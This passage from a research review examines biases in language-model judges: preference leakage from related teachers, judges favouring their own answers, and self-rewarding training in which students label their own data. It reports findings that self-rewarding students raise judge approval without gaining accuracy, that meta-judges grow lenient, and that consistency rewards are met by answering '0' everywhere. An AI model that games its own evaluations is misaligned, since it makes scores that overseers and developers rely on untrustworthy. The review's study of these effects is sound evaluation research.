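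The score adds the biases of two judges, so it also overstates the bias a developer should expect from a single related judge. The 18-point gap between GPT-4o and Gemini consists of about 6 points from one judge and 13 from the other.

### How close the relation has to be

Li and colleagues ran most of their further tests on one comparison, between the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini. To test inheritance, they had each student write answers and trained a new Mistral on each set, with GPT-4o and Gemini still judging. To test family relations, they kept the original students and changed the judges.

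| Relation between teacher and judge | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Inheritance, same prompts in both rounds | 19.3% |
| Inheritance, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same series (judges GPT-4-turbo and Gemini-1.5-pro) | 8.9% |
| Different series (judges GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini-1.0-pro) | 2.8% |

The inheritance result is the most awkward for developers because the leakage passed through an intermediate model almost undiminished. A developer could train a model on the answers of a small open model without knowing that the open model had learned from GPT-4o, and GPT-4o could still give the new model an inflated grade.

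Switching to another judge in the same family cut the score by more than half. GPT-4 and GPT-4-turbo in SP²DPO are about this closely related. The 2.8% for different series is harder to interpret because GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini-1.0-pro are also weaker judges. Their random errors would pull both win rates towards 50% and shrink the gap whether or not any bias remained.

The leakage score also rose with the teacher's share of the training data. Li and colleagues kept the total at 30,000 answers and set the teacher's share at 10%, 30%, 50% and 70%, filling the rest with human-written answers or answers from many other models. They found no threshold below which the leakage disappeared.

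### Copied answers and labelled pairs

The students so far learned by imitating a teacher's answers, but Li and colleagues also tried DPO, using teachers only to label which answers were better. They fine-tuned Mistral on human-written data, took two answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, had GPT-4o and Gemini each label the better one, and trained one student on each set of labels. In another variant, they kept the student's weights fixed and put four of a teacher's answers in its prompt as examples.

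| How the teacher influenced the student | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on its answers | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| DPO on its labels | 7.7% | 2.7% | 5.2% |
| Four of its answers as examples in the prompt | −4.2% | −1.1% | −2.7% |

This is somewhat reassuring for a pipeline whose teacher only labels pairs. An annotator related to the judge seems to do much less damage than a related model that writes the training answers, because it can pass on its preferences through only one bit per pair.

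But the leakage score detects only preferences that differ between the two annotators. If GPT-4o and Gemini agreed about most pairs, their students had nearly the same training data and would have turned out similar. Suppose both annotators rate long answers higher than people do. Both students learn to write long answers and both judges score them higher for it, so the leakage score stays at zero even though each student's win rate against an outside model has gone up. Human grades could have revealed this kind of inflation, but Li and colleagues report none for the DPO students.

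Real preference data also tends to mix a judge's labels with text the judge wrote. When GPT-4 rated its own answer highest in UltraFeedback, DPO pushed the student towards GPT-4's text as well as its verdict. Zephyr and the SP²DPO students all trained on such pairs. Labels can also carry traits that no reader would notice in the answers, and separate experiments have tested this.

### What the judges respond to

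A judge might favour its student because it recognises the student's answers. Li and colleagues asked the three judges to pick out answers from models trained on their own output, and the judges did no better than guessing. GPT-4o was right 41.0% of the time when it saw one answer and 52.0% when it chose between two. LLaMA was right 29.8% of the time when it chose between two. Yet the answers differed enough that BERT, a small language model often used to classify text, learned to tell the three teachers' students apart with 82.4% accuracy, where guessing would give 33%. A developer therefore can't rule out leakage by asking a judge whether it recognises an answer.

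Much of the signature is in surface features such as style and format. Li and colleagues had Qwen-3-8B rewrite the students' answers to remove one kind of feature at a time while keeping the meaning. They used Gemini-2.0 because Gemini-1.5 had been retired. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% without the original style, 9.8% without the format and 11.2% without the wording. For LLaMA and Gemini, it fell from 18.8% to about 14.5% without the style or the format, and hardly changed without the wording. Some of the reduction may come from the rewriting itself, because any rewriting by a third model makes two students' answers more alike, and the experiment had no control in which Qwen rewrote the answers without removing a particular feature.

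Leakage was lowest on mathematics questions, where an answer is right or wrong, and higher on programming and writing questions. It was also higher when the judge's stated reasons concerned fairness than when they concerned completeness.

Smaller students showed somewhat more leakage. The average score was 26.8% for the LLaMA-3 student with 1 billion weights and 23.4% for the one with 8 billion. Among Qwen3 students, it was 31.8% at 0.6 billion weights, 24.1% at 4 billion and 25.6% at 14 billion. Li and colleagues suggest that a small student can learn little from a teacher beyond the features that recur in every answer, such as their format. The decline levels off at around 4 billion weights in the Qwen3 family, and they tested no student above 14 billion, so the results don't show whether a much larger student would avoid leakage.

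Li and colleagues also looked for leakage on a public leaderboard. They compared the ranks of about 40 models on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a version of GPT-4 was the judge, and on LMArena, where people vote between anonymous answers. Three sizes of Vicuna, an early open chat model trained on the output of OpenAI's models, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher under GPT-4, and the only version of GPT-4 in the comparison ranked one place higher. Many other differences between the leaderboards could explain the Vicunas' combined gain of four places.

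### Correcting the judge

Li and colleagues tested several corrections on comparisons where humans had already chosen the winner and one answer came from a student of GPT-4, such as Vicuna. They measured "error bias", which, unlike the leakage score, treats the human verdicts as correct. If a judge wrongly picks the answer it may favour in 30% of the comparisons that answer should lose, and wrongly rejects it in 12% of those it should win, the error bias is the difference, 18 percentage points.

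| Correction | Error bias |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Tell the judge to be impartial | 18.3 |
| Have the judge reason step by step | 15.6 |
| Paraphrase the text before judging | 18.7 |
| Apply one correction to all verdicts | 20.7 |
| Contextual calibration | 7.3 |

Contextual calibration, the only method that helped much, estimates the judge's bias from similar held-out comparisons and adjusts the verdict by that amount. It requires suitable held-out comparisons for each kind of question, and a developer with human verdicts on that many answers could also use them to grade the student directly. Paraphrasing failed, even though removing style in the rewriting experiment nearly halved the leakage for one pair of judges. The two tests used different answers and measures, and Li and colleagues don't reconcile the results.

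Developers who train their own judges face a related problem, because a small judge usually learns from a larger model's verdicts and can inherit its bias. In *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Mistral-7B to judge using GPT-4's verdicts and written explanations. They tested it on pairs in which GPT-4 had written a deliberately bad answer and another model a better one. Mistral chose the better answer 32.2% of the time before this training and 18.2% afterwards. Its agreement with human verdicts on MT-Bench rose from 57.1% to 70.0%, so an ordinary accuracy test would have shown only an improvement.

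The remedy of Liu, Li and colleagues adds a smaller "assistant" model, either GPT-3.5-turbo or Qwen2.5-7B, and has three stages:

1. The assistant labels the same pairs as GPT-4. The researchers train an auxiliary model with DPO on a sample of pairs where the two agree, then use it to score every pair. They discard the pairs in which the labelled winner isn't clearly ahead.
2. The assistant lists serious flaws in both answers and rewrites GPT-4's explanation to take account of them, since GPT-4 tends to praise depth and vividness and to overlook faults such as an answer that is off the topic.
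3. The small judge trains on the remaining labels and the rewritten explanations.

With GPT-3.5-turbo as the assistant, accuracy on the trick pairs rose from 18.2% to 39.1%, and agreement with humans on MT-Bench stayed about the same. Filtering the labels alone gave 27.4% and rewriting the explanations alone gave 33.5%, so here too more of the bias seems to be passed on through text than through labels. The result depends on how strict the filter is, with accuracy at 27.7% for a looser threshold and 23.9% for a stricter one.

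Even the best version picked the bad GPT-4 answer in about six cases out of ten. A simpler change, training the judge only on Qwen2.5-7B's judgements, worked nearly as well, scoring 36.0% on the trick pairs compared with 37.3% for the full method with Qwen as assistant. This judge lost 2 to 5 points on most of the ordinary tests because its teacher was weaker.

Other teams use judges unrelated to the teacher. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), which tested small models for summarising articles, used three judges from three companies, none from the teacher's or student's model family. In *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking*, Nahhas, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained models to rank children's stories by cultural relevance. Llama-3.1-8B supplied the training scores and Yi-1.5-9B gave the final grades. The team never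 used Yi's grades to choose settings or pick the best version, a stricter rule than He and colleagues followed for SP²DPO. The best ranker still scored 0.771 on a standard measure of ranking quality, compared with 0.571 for a random order. The study shows that gains can hold up under a separate judge, but not how much a shared judge would have inflated them, because Nahhas and colleagues did not also grade the ranker with Llama.

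### Studies that found no leakage

In October 2026, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues tested whether LLM judges favour related models and found no such bias (*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*). They trained two student models, Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, to coach dental hygiene students, using examples written by Claude Sonnet 5. Five judges scored the models' answers to 200 new scenarios on seven qualities, such as correctness and safety.

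One test compared the Qwen and Granite judges with a neutral Gemma judge to see whether they favoured the student from their own family. Five of the 14 comparisons leaned towards the judge's own family, but none of those five differences was distinguishable from zero. The only clear difference was in the opposite direction: the Qwen judge graded the Qwen student's correctness more harshly. The judges in this test were related to the student's backbone, which is a different link from the one Li and colleagues studied.

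The other test checked whether Claude Sonnet 5.5, a judge related to the teacher, favoured students of Claude Sonnet 5. If it did, the scores it gave should have risen relative to those given by OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol as the students trained on more of Claude Sonnet 5's examples. Between 1,000 and 3,800 examples, three of the 14 differences between the judges' scores clearly moved in that direction and six clearly moved in the opposite direction. No quality showed the expected change in both students.

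This evidence is weaker than it may seem. Even the smallest training set consisted entirely of Claude's text, so a student could have absorbed Claude's style within the first 1,000 examples. DeShong and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't detect a constant bias. Many scores were also close to the maximum, so favouritism could have raised them only slightly. The judge and teacher were two models from the same family, a relation for which Li and colleagues had found leakage of 8.9% or less.

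In *ConceptMix++*, Gan, Tinaz and colleagues (2025) improved prompts for image generators over several rounds, using GPT-4o's scores and comments, and then had GPT-4o grade the final images. To test for leakage, meaning that the gains merely reflected GPT-4o's preferences, they repeated the process with scores and comments from InternVL3-8B, a small open model, and kept GPT-4o as the final judge. The grade for Stable Diffusion 3.5 rose from 0.226 with the original prompts to 0.354 with GPT-4o's guidance and 0.358 with InternVL's. For DALL·E 3, it rose from 0.292 to 0.419 and 0.386, respectively. At most about a quarter of DALL·E's gain could therefore be specific to GPT-4o, and InternVL's weaker guidance might explain that part too.

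No model's weights changed in this experiment, and the judge answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether an image contained exactly four cows. Li and colleagues found the least leakage on factual questions like these. The result is weak evidence about students trained to write essays, but it suggests that a developer can limit leakage by giving the judge specific facts to check.

Human scores allow a more direct test. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) used them to test judges on answers from three model families. It subtracted the human scores from the judges' scores, then removed the part of the difference that also appeared in scores from judges outside the family that wrote the answers. The remaining preference for a judge's own family was within 0.04 standard deviations of zero in all three families. But in a medical evaluation in November 2026, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026)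 found that every judge favoured its own model's answers, including judges whose answers ranked among the worst.

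## Self-preference: a model grading its own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers more than their quality warrants. Researchers have mostly studied the simplest case, in which the same model, with the same weights, writes and grades the answers. A developer who trains a student from an open model can also use the original model as the judge. The student and judge then share a backbone, and the judge grades answers much like those it would have written.

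### Recognition and preference

By early 2024, several teams had noticed that GPT-4 rated its own text highly in benchmarks where it was the judge. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarise 2,000 news articles. The researchers then gave each model pairs of summaries, one its own and one by another model or a human, and prompted it to pick either the better summary or the one it had written. Swapping the order of the summaries reversed GPT-4's preference in 25% of cases and Llama 2's in 89%, so the researchers used both orders and averaged the model's probabilities. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time.

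Fine-tuning on summaries of 500 articles raised GPT-3.5's and Llama 2's accuracy at recognising their own summaries above 90%. Across the fine-tuned versions, self-preference rose roughly linearly with recognition accuracy. Versions fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as finding the summary with more vowels, fit the same line. In another test, the researchers labelled each summary with its source, sometimes falsely. On one of the two news datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 favoured whichever summary carried their own name. The other dataset showed no clear effect, and neither did Llama 2.

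Panickssery and colleagues called this initial evidence that recognition causes self-preference, and acknowledged that they had not measured which summaries were better. They argued indirectly that at least one model must be overrating its own summaries, because two models can't both be right if their rates of self-preference on the same pairs add up to more than 100%. For example, the total would be 120% if GPT-4 preferred its own summary in 65% of pairs and GPT-3.5 preferred its own in 55%. The actual totals also exceeded 100%, but they don't show which model overrates its own summaries.

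### When a judge is right to prefer itself

Suppose a judge and a rival model each answer 100 questions, and the judge's answer is better on 70 of them. A perfect judge would pick its own answer 70 times, which is a high rate but involves no bias.

Ordinary mistakes also complicate this, because they pull win rates towards 50%, as they do in tests for preference leakage. If the judge's answers were better on 30 of 100 questions and it gave the wrong verdict 20% of the time, whoever wrote the answers, it would pick its own 24 + 14 = 38 times and appear to overrate itself by 8 points. To find favouritism, a study has to correct for both the real difference in quality and the judge's ordinary mistakes.

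Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, controlled for answer quality. They used the majority verdict of three unrelated models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3) as a "gold" judgment, and subtracted the gold win rate from the win rate a judge gave its own answers. On 500 AlpacaEval questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave itself a win rate of 52.3% against Llama-3.1-70B, which was 2.2 points below the gold win rate of 54.5%. Without the gold judgments, Qwen would seem slightly biased towards itself, because Llama as judge gave Qwen only 50.0%. The gold judgments are approximate, as human annotators agreed with them 74% of the time on 100 pairs.

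Small models seemed far more biased on this measure. Against Llama-3.1-70B, the excess was 41.7 points for a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and 2.1 points for one with 14 billion. Ordinary judging mistakes probably explain most of that gap. The smaller model rarely writes the better answer, so even if it picked winners at random, it would choose its own answer far more often than it should.

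### Checkable answers

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) replaced gold judges with tasks that have checkable answers: mathematics problems (MATH500), multiple-choice knowledge questions (MMLU) and short programs (MBPP+). They had eleven judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models, and examined pairs in which exactly one answer was right. Models that solved more of the tasks were also better at judging the answers, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90.

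When Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer to a mathematics problem over a rival model's, its answer was the right one about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the rival's was right, it chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures can hold because a strong model is seldom wrong where its rival is right. Suppose its answer is the right one in 96 of 100 pairs and it picks all 96. If it also picks its own answer in 86% of the other four pairs, it adds about 3.4 wrong choices. It has then chosen its own answer about 99.4 times and been right in 96 of them, or about 97%.

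The 86% may reflect strong favouritism, or the model may be repeating its own mistakes. A model that solves a problem wrongly is likely to judge it wrongly too. If it misreads the question both times, it will reject the right answer no matter who wrote the wrong one.

### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested that explanation. For each question on which the judge's answer was wrong or inferior, they found another model that had also failed, and had the judge compare that model's answer with the same better one. Let $s_J(a,b)$ be the probability that judge $J$ prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$. The remaining self-preference is then

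$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[s_J(o_J,o_R) - s_J(o_K,o_R)\bigr],$$

where $o_J$ is the judge's own answer, $o_K$ is the other model's failed answer, $o_R$ is the better answer, and the average runs over the questions that both models failed. If a judge gives its own wrong answers 60% and another model's wrong answers 50%, only 10 points count as self-preference.

The team re-ran four earlier studies, including the three above, on 37,448 comparisons. On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference also appeared when the wrong answer came from another model, which leaves 10.4%. In half of the tests, the remainder was no longer statistically significant. Some of the results, with all preferences in per cent:

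| Judge and task | Preference for own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, AlpacaEval | 49.8 | −0.2 | 1,476 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AlpacaEval | 39.1 | 6.8 | 2,038 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, mathematics | 28.3 | −2.1 | 73 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1 | 20.0 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, knowledge questions | 62.0 | 19.3 | 50 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, knowledge questions | 65.4 | 23.3 | 58 |
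| GPT-4, news summaries (XSum) | 47.2 | −22.8 | 104 |

These are average probabilities, so they don't match the verdict counts of Chen, Wei and colleagues. The smallest Qwen model performs at chance, as the argument about guessing predicts. GPT-4's result fits poorly with the 2024 finding, because GPT-4 showed less preference for its own inferior summaries than for other models' inferior summaries. However, GPT-5, which comes from the same company as GPT-4, judged which summaries were inferior.

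The average also obscures differences between judges, because reductions of more than 100% for some offset cases in which much of the bias remained. Qwen2.5-72B kept between 31% and 40% of its measured bias on all three checkable tasks. Larger judges tended to keep more of their bias, although Llama-3.3-70B kept none on mathematics.

The control could overstate or understate self-preference. Another model's wrong answer may be more obviously wrong than the judge's own, so a difference would remain even if the judge showed no favouritism. If the substitute came from a model related to the judge, the subtraction would also remove any favouritism towards related models. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test using only substitutes that reached the same wrong answer as the judge, and got similar but less precise results.

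### Pairs of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, measured self-preference by comparing answers of similar quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 other models' answers to 100 AlpacaEval prompts, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25 on a ten-point scale. They showed each judge its own answer and an equal one in both orders, and counted how often it chose its own both times. They then subtracted how often the judge chose a given answer both times when other models had written both answers.

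Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, a bias of +30.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19.3% of the time against a baseline of 42.2%, a bias of −22.9 points. Of the 20 models, eight significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly favoured other models' answers.

Yang and colleagues' baseline only partly cancels a judge's general preferences about length and style, although they argue that it cancels them. A judge that always picks the longer answer and also writes the longest answers would choose its own every time. In pairs written by other models, a given answer is the longer one only half the time, so the judge would score +50 points even though it ignores authorship. A negative score could likewise come from a judge that dislikes some feature of its own writing. A score near zero doesn't establish fairness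 either. Llama-3.2-3B scored −0.1 points, but it also did no better than chance at telling clearly good answers from clearly worse ones.

Changing the prompt reduced the bias of four of the most biased judges by 31.5% on average. The new prompt had each judge choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer chosen on most of these criteria won.

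### Explicit criteria don't remove it

A rubric lists specific criteria, and the judge decides whether an answer meets each one. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested 12 judges on criteria that a program can verify, such as whether a text contains no commas or whether code passes a particular test. They measured how often each judge marked a criterion as met when the answer had failed it. They divided the judge's rate for its own answers by its rate for answers from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

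On the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, Qwen3-235B wrongly passed 80% of its own failures and 62% of other models' failures, a ratio of 1.30. Eleven of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two ratios differed significantly from 1. The programming results were more extreme, with GPT-5 wrongly passing 38% of the tests it had failed and 1.9% of those unrelated models had failed, a ratio of 20.

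GPT-5 was also the best of the 12 at programming, so its bugs may be harder to spot. To allow for this, Pombal and colleagues looked only at tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed. The ratio was still about 5.5. This check is similar to the swap that Roytburg and colleagues made, and here a large difference remains.

Many rubrics also contain criteria that no program can check, such as those about tone and communication in HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judges as the reference and adjusted for each judge's general leniency. GPT-5 overscored its own answers by 4.6 points out of 100, and Gemma-3-4B by 10.9. The two Llama 4 judges scored their own answers more harshly than those of unrelated models.

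Rubrics still have an advantage, because self-preference on IFEval was considerably stronger when judges compared two answers directly. A majority vote of five judges from different families also helped, cutting the ratio for GPT-5's programs from 20 to 4.2. Some bias remained, partly because judges from different families tend to miss the same failures.

### Familiar text, recognised text and shared mistakes

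One proposed cause is familiarity. A language model gives its own text a high probability, or equivalently a low perplexity. If judges simply favour low-perplexity text, self-preference should disappear among answers with equally low perplexity. Pombal and colleagues tested this in nine open judges. In the quarter of answers with the lowest perplexity, the ratio was 0.94 on IFEval and 1.03 on HealthBench, but it was 1.48 on the programming tests, where familiarity therefore can't be the whole cause.

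The programming results differed more clearly by whether the judge recognised its own program. The ratio was 1.88 for the judges' own programs that they identified as theirs and 0.72 for those they didn't. On IFEval the gap was small, at 1.16 and 1.09. This is only a correlation, since a judge may attribute an answer to itself because it agrees with the answer.

Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to reduce self-preference by disguising which model wrote each answer. Five models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and explained their choices. Another model then replaced two words in the judge's own explanation with synonyms. The judges became worse at recognising their own answers and chose their own wrong answers less often. The same edits had a much smaller effect on judges that had written neither answer, so worse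 wording can't explain most of the change.

Mahbub and Feng then had each judge paraphrase the rival's answer, so that both explanations were in the judge's own style. Recognition and harmful self-preference both rose. Without a difference in style, the judges seem to have chosen the answer they agreed with and identified it as their own. Style also had a separate effect, as the three larger judges became more likely to accept a rival's correct option when it came with an explanation they had written themselves.

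Hiding authorship can therefore remove the part of self-preference that depends on wording. Chen, Wang and colleagues also found that the excess Llama-3.1-8B gave itself fell from 18.7 points to 7.2 when DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both answers in one style. Disguising the answers can't stop a judge from favouring those that match its own beliefs, and a judge that ignored its beliefs about what is correct would be useless.

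Having the judge reason more is a less dependable remedy. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned step by step before the verdict. Roytburg and colleagues found no consistent benefit after applying their control, and Qwen judges tended to become more biased. Pombal and colleagues saw no reduction in self-preference on IFEval when GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned for longer.

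### When a self-judged score misleads

For most judges, then, little of the reported bias is favouritism. The clearest exceptions are strong judges on questions they get wrong, where an excess of about 20 points can remain. If such questions make up a tenth of the comparisons, that excess adds only 2 points to the overall win rate.

But a developer measuring a student's quality has to account for mistakes the judge and student share, as well as favouritism. On knowledge questions, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average preference of 62%. Only 19 points of this count as self-preference after the control, but the full 62% is preference for wrong answers. An unrelated judge with different weaknesses might have given those answers a much lower preference.

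A trained student no longer has the same weights as its judge, but the judge may still favour its answers. As a judge, GPT-5 wrongly accepted failed programs from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from the same company, about 12 times as often as those from unrelated models.

A self-judged score is safest for comparing two versions of the same student. Suppose training raises a student's true win rate against a rival from 50% to 55%, and a related judge adds 5 points both times. The judged win rates are 55% and 60%, which give the correct gain of 5 points but overstate the student's lead over the rival. If training also makes the student's answers more appealing to that judge, and the bonus grows from 2 points to 7, the measured gain is 10 points, twice the true gain. None of these studies measured how the bonus changes while a student trains. A developer can check for a growing bonus by having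 a program, people or an unrelated judge grade both versions on a sample of questions, including some that the shared backbone gets wrong.

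## Self-rewarding training: the student labels its own data

In self-rewarding training, the student learns from its own verdicts, so a wrong verdict can change what it writes next. When a model overrates its own answers in an evaluation, the score is misleading but the model's weights stay the same. Several teams still saw good reasons to let a student label its own data, and their first results were encouraging.

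### The case for merging student and annotator

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, objected that the frozen reward model in RLHF learns from a fixed set of human preferences and can't improve afterwards, however good the student becomes. They wanted an annotator that improves along with the student. Grading an answer is a task that a prompt can describe, so a model that gets better at following instructions may also get better at grading.

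Self-labelling also removes the need for an outside teacher, which matters most when no better model exists to learn from. A third advantage is that the labels apply to the student's current answers, though a separate frozen annotator can label those too.

A student may lose little by training without an outside teacher. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), a student with 1.5 billion weights did nearly as well on four benchmarks when it judged its own answers as when models with 7 to 30 billion weights judged them.

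### One round, step by step

Yuan and colleagues started from Llama 2 70B, a much larger student than most experiments on annotators use. They produced the first model, M1, by fine-tuning it on 3,200 human-written answers from the public Open Assistant dataset and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. A model wrote the justifications and scores in the grading examples, and the team kept only the examples whose scores ranked the answers as human raters had.

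Each round then had five steps:

1. A separate, fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new prompts.
2. The current student writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same student grades each answer out of 5, with one point for each criterion the answer meets, such as relevance or clarity. It does this three times and takes the average.
4. The answer with the highest score becomes the chosen one and the answer with the lowest score the rejected one. If all the scores are equal, the prompt yields no pair.
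5. The student trains on the pairs with DPO and becomes the next model.

M1 produced 3,964 pairs, which turned it into M2. M2 produced 6,942 pairs, which turned it into M3.

The student finishes labelling before each round of DPO starts, so the annotator changes only between rounds. M2 can still learn mistakes from M1's labels, and it then labels the data used to train M3.

### Results of the first experiment

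| Model | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 | Agreement with human rankings | Answer length relative to M1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 9.94% | 78.7% | 1.0 |
| M2 | 15.38% | 80.4% | 1.4 |
| M3 | 20.44% | 81.7% | 2.3 |

The win rates come from GPT-4, which compared each model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. In January 2024, M3's win rate of 20.44% was higher than those of Claude 2 and one version of GPT-4. The win rates are not corrected for length, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers may explain part of the gain. In a small blind test, three of the researchers compared answers to 50 prompts and also preferred the later models more often.

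The gains were weakest in mathematics and reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 60.3% for M1 to 57.7% for M3. Yuan and colleagues attribute this kind of result to their prompts, few of which required reasoning.

The student got better at grading, but mostly because of the human rankings. Adding these grading examples to the initial fine-tuning raised its agreement with people from 65.1% to 78.7%, and the two self-rewarding rounds added 3 more points. Yuan and colleagues measured this agreement on answers that people had written, so their results can't show whether M3 had become better at ranking its own answers, which a further round would have needed.

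The experiment also used an outside model, Claude 2, to compare successive checkpoints and decide when each round should stop. No run kept M1 as the annotator for M2's answers, so the results don't show how much the annotator's improvement contributed. Using M1 to label M2's fresh answers might have worked almost as well.

### Training the judge as well

Self-rewarding trains the student to write better answers, and any improvement in its grading is a by-product. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) tried to train both skills by giving the model a third role. As a "meta-judge", the model compares two of its own judgements of the same answer to pick the more accurate one. It then trains on the resulting preference pairs of judgements as well as the usual pairs of answers.

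The student was Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In each of four rounds it wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and judged every answer 11 times. To keep the answers from growing, the team chose the shortest of the answers with near-top scores. The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, again with GPT-4 as judge, were, in per cent:

| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
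| Self-rewarding with length control | 25.5 | 26.9 | 30.4 | 34.9 | 35.5 |
| Meta-rewarding | 25.5 | 27.9 | 32.7 | 35.5 | 39.4 |

The self-generated labels worked better than those of an outside reward model with 34 billion weights. Training on the outside model's labels gave only 24.6% after one round, perhaps because that model tends to score long answers higher.

These gains are surprising because the student was a poor judge of ordinary pairs. On 170 pairs of answers from the original model, its agreement with GPT-4 was 56.0% before training and 57.4% after four rounds of meta-rewarding, where guessing would give 50%. The training pairs were easier, since each contained the best and worst of seven answers by the student's own scores. On pairs picked this way, agreement with GPT-4 reached 64.5%, or 79.3% without ties. Plain self-rewarding reached 64.4% by the fourth round, so the extra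 judge training gave no lasting advantage on this measure.

Judge training also made the student a more lenient annotator. Early on, the meta-judge chose the judgement with the higher score 63.0% of the time. One round later it did so 97.7% of the time, and when the scores were equal it strongly favoured whichever judgement came first. The student learned from these choices to give higher scores. Its average score for a fixed set of answers from the original model rose from 4.1 to above 4.7 out of 5, which left little room to tell good answers from better ones. The team trained the judge only in the first two rounds and names these biases as an obstacle to further progress.

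The contrast between answers can also shrink as the student improves, because even its worst answer to a prompt may be good. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) therefore takes the rejected answers from an earlier version of the student.

### A frozen copy or the current student

A developer can use self-labelling and still freeze the annotator by keeping a copy of the starting model. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) uses such a copy in what it calls a self-rewarding baseline. Freezing the annotator prevents it from improving, but also from developing the kind of leniency that arose under meta-rewarding.

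*What Is Missing* (Stranges and Yang, 2026) compared a frozen annotator with one that changes as the student trains. The student, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, was trained with online DPO on its current answers. Either a frozen copy of the starting model or the current student wrote a note on what each answer was missing, and a program scored the answer by how similar the note was to it. In 1,000 comparisons against the starting model, the student won 52.0% after training with the frozen annotator, 51.3% with the changing one and 49.9% with random labels. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the differences could easily be chance. The training hardly improved the student under either annotator, so this experiment is a poor test of which annotator is better.

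### Consistency without correctness

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that repeated self-rewarding can overcome a poor starting model. But its reward is the log-probability that the model gives to its own answer, whereas Yuan and colleagues used a written verdict. This difference limits how far the proof explains the gains from self-rewarding.

Suppose each round maximises this reward minus a drift penalty of weight 1. The best next model is then

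$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{\log \pi_t(y\mid x)} = \pi_t(y\mid x)^2.$$

Each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. A model that gives the right answer 60% and a wrong one 40% will give the right answer 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. The reward doesn't depend on whether an answer is right, so if the model starts with 60% on the wrong answer, the same rounds raise that answer to 96%. Fu and colleagues prove that the model can overcome a weak start, but by this they mean low confidence in its own most likely answer.

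Other rewards based on agreement have a similar weakness. If a student earns reward whenever its answer matches the majority of its own attempts, it can get the full reward by answering "0" to every mathematics problem, as Zhang, Yao and colleagues point out in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025).

### An audit with hidden answers

AlpacaEval can't fully establish whether self-labelled students improve, because another language model grades the responses. A program can check the answers to mathematics problems, and *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reported that earlier self-rewarding methods did poorly on them. Zhou's *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (July 2026) tested what students learn from their own verdicts on GSM8K.

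The main student was Qwen3-4B. In each round it wrote four answers to each of 128 training problems, then served as the training judge and scored them without seeing the correct answers. Zhou paired answers the model had accepted with ones it had rejected, and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. A program also compared the student's final answers with those in the dataset, but the results had no influence on training.

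On the 1,319 test problems, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 0.716 to 0.938, averaged over three runs, while accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202.

### How far approval can exceed accuracy

Two error rates determine the gap between the judge's approval and the student's accuracy. Let $a$ be the student's accuracy, $f$ the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts and $m$ the share of right answers that it rejects. The approval rate is $p = a(1-m) + (1-a)f$, so the gap is

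$$p - a = (1-a)f - am.$$

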